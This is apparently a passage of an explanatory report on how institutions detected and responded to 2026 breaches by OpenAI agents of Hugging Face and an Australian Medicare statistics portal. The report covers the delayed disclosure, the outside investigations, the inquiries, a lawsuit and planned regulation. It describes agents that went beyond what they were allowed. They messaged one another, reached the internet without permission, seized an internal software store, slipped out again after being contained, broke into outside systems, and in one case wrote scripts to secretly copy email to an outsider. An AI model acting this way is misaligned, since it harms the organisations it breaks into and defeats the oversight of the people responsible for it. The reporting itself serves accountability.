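Defenders also benefit from AI. In October 2026, researchers used an OpenAI model to find a flaw in a programming language behind a large share of the world's websites, and governments rushed to fix it. That month the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, said it had issued more than 4,400 warnings about possible malicious activity in a year, up 80% (The Straits Times, *Australia warns of ‘unprecedented’ AI threat*). Some of the increase may come from better detection.

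People who already hold power can use protective tools as well. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt warn that coordination tools could help small groups gain power and keep it at everyone else's expense. A government could watch its opponents with software meant for spotting secret weapons plants, and a large company with good forecasts could start lobbying against a rule before campaigners knew the rule was coming.

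Public bodies are also often slower to adopt AI than the firms they oversee, as the surveys of financial regulators found. This is sometimes sensible, because adding AI to a badly run network may only give attackers another way in. iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI* reports that an official advisory told Australian agencies in 2026 that they did not need the most advanced models to stay protected and should first fix security basics they had long neglected. But an agency that has neither fixed the basics nor adopted better tools falls further behind as attackers improve.

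### Two breaches

In the summer of 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke into other organisations' computers. The two best-documented cases did little lasting damage, but they tested whether institutions could notice, explain and respond to a new kind of accident.

| | Hugging Face | Medicare statistics portal |
|---|---|---|
| Break-in | 11–13 July | 19 June, Australian time |
| OpenAI's discovery | 20 July | By 12 August |
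| The victim's discovery | By 16 July, on its own | 11 September, from OpenAI's email |
| Public disclosure | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI | 24 September by the prime minister |
| Outside investigation | METR and Redwood Research, published 26 August | Government agencies, recommendations published 10 November |
| Official response | Senators' questions in September, California lawsuit in November | Taskforce in September, new law due in 2027 |
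| Main evidence | OpenAI's records of its agents, Hugging Face's records of its servers | OpenAI's records of its agent, the government's server logs |

OpenAI had several chances to prevent the attack on Hugging Face. According to its incident report, agents in its tests began leaving one another messages in May, and some reached the internet without permission. An internal team noticed around 26 May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, but the staff on call advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, staff found that agents had taken control of an internal software store, and shut it down. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents had found another way out.

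OpenAI's monitoring had worked, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand the agents' messages. The company acknowledges it could have reacted sooner. Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, objects to calling the agents rogue, because people had decided to switch off some of the agents' safeguards, according to The Korea Times' *What to know about AI hacking blamed on rogue OpenAI models* (2026).

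Hugging Face did better, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. It caught the intrusion, reported it to law enforcement and told the public without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. After another alarm on 19 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face logins among files its agents had stored. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those logins because of the attack. Until the companies shared their findings, neither could tell that they were investigating the same incident.

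The outside investigators also depended on OpenAI, which chose them and whose records they needed. OpenAI hired the security firm CrowdStrike to check its main findings and arranged for METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and the safety research group Redwood Research to examine the agents' behaviour. This was still much better than having no outside review.

### Eighty-eight days

The Medicare case was slower and more worrying. An OpenAI agent researching medical spending got past the controls on a portal that publishes statistics about Australia's public health insurance. It retrieved aggregate statistics and internal file names, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patients' records.

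Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, took it offline 88 days later. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, OpenAI did not record the breach for about 54 days, then took another 29 days to email the agency, using an inbox for public tip-offs. The agency took five more days to read the email, confirm the weakness and shut the portal down. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about the breach four days after that.

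Services Australia had apparently not noticed the breach before the email. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the breach might never have come to light without it. In 2024 the national auditor had already found the agency's arrangements for handling cyber incidents only "partly effective", according to GovTech Review's *Some agencies unprepared for a significant cyber incident* (2024).

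OpenAI's email served as a backup when the agency's detection failed, like the courts in the earlier example. But the email came from the company that had caused the breach, and it depended on that company deciding to search its own records and report what it found.

AI made the search possible. OpenAI said it was spending more than $500,000 a day to have its models examine about 50,000 terabytes of data, and it has told more than 100 organisations about incidents. A government could not easily repeat that work, even with access to the data. Anthropic says it checked hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar breaches of Australian government websites. Outsiders have to rely on both companies' accounts, so the only known cases are those that a victim noticed or a company chose to report.

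### Inquiries and promises

American politicians responded within weeks of OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face attack. *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions in September and gave it until 1 October to answer. Other lawmakers from both parties demanded information too. On 16 September, OpenAI introduced a new process for reporting safety problems and disclosed six more incidents.

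Reporting appears to have improved. Kwon told the Australian inquiry that OpenAI now alerts victims before it fully understands an incident, and that it had recently told the New South Wales government about another hack within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. On 18 November, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an outsider, though the agent never ran them. The incident was a few weeks old by then, and no victim could have reported it.

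California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. He cites 80 incidents as signs of a "loss of control" and accuses the company of putting growth ahead of safety, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports. OpenAI rejects the accusation and says that every large developer faces such risks. The suit relies partly on California's law against unfair competition, so the state did not have to wait for a new AI law. The suit could also let a court demand records that OpenAI has so far shared voluntarily.

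OpenAI has also agreed to let four outside groups, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, study its internal models and safeguards. They will see far more than outsiders usually do. But Apollo can examine only models and training periods agreed in advance, and OpenAI can withhold material for security or commercial reasons, according to Inc. Russia.

On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of its review. It plans a safety regulator that could penalise companies for failing to report incidents quickly or refusing independent checks of their models. It is also considering a criminal offence for developers that fail to take reasonable steps to stop their models causing harm, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The review recommended only that the government "consider" mandatory reporting, though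 ministers presented it as settled, as Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) points out. The bill is due in parliament in 2027, so reporting remains largely voluntary until then.

The federal police have not opened a criminal investigation, and say that nobody has formally reported a crime. The government has not published the full review, apparently for national security reasons. Services Australia helped conduct that review, although its own failure to notice the breach was part of the problem. Much of what the public knows about the agency's response comes from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, which the responsible minister released on 23 November at Senator Fatima Payman's request.
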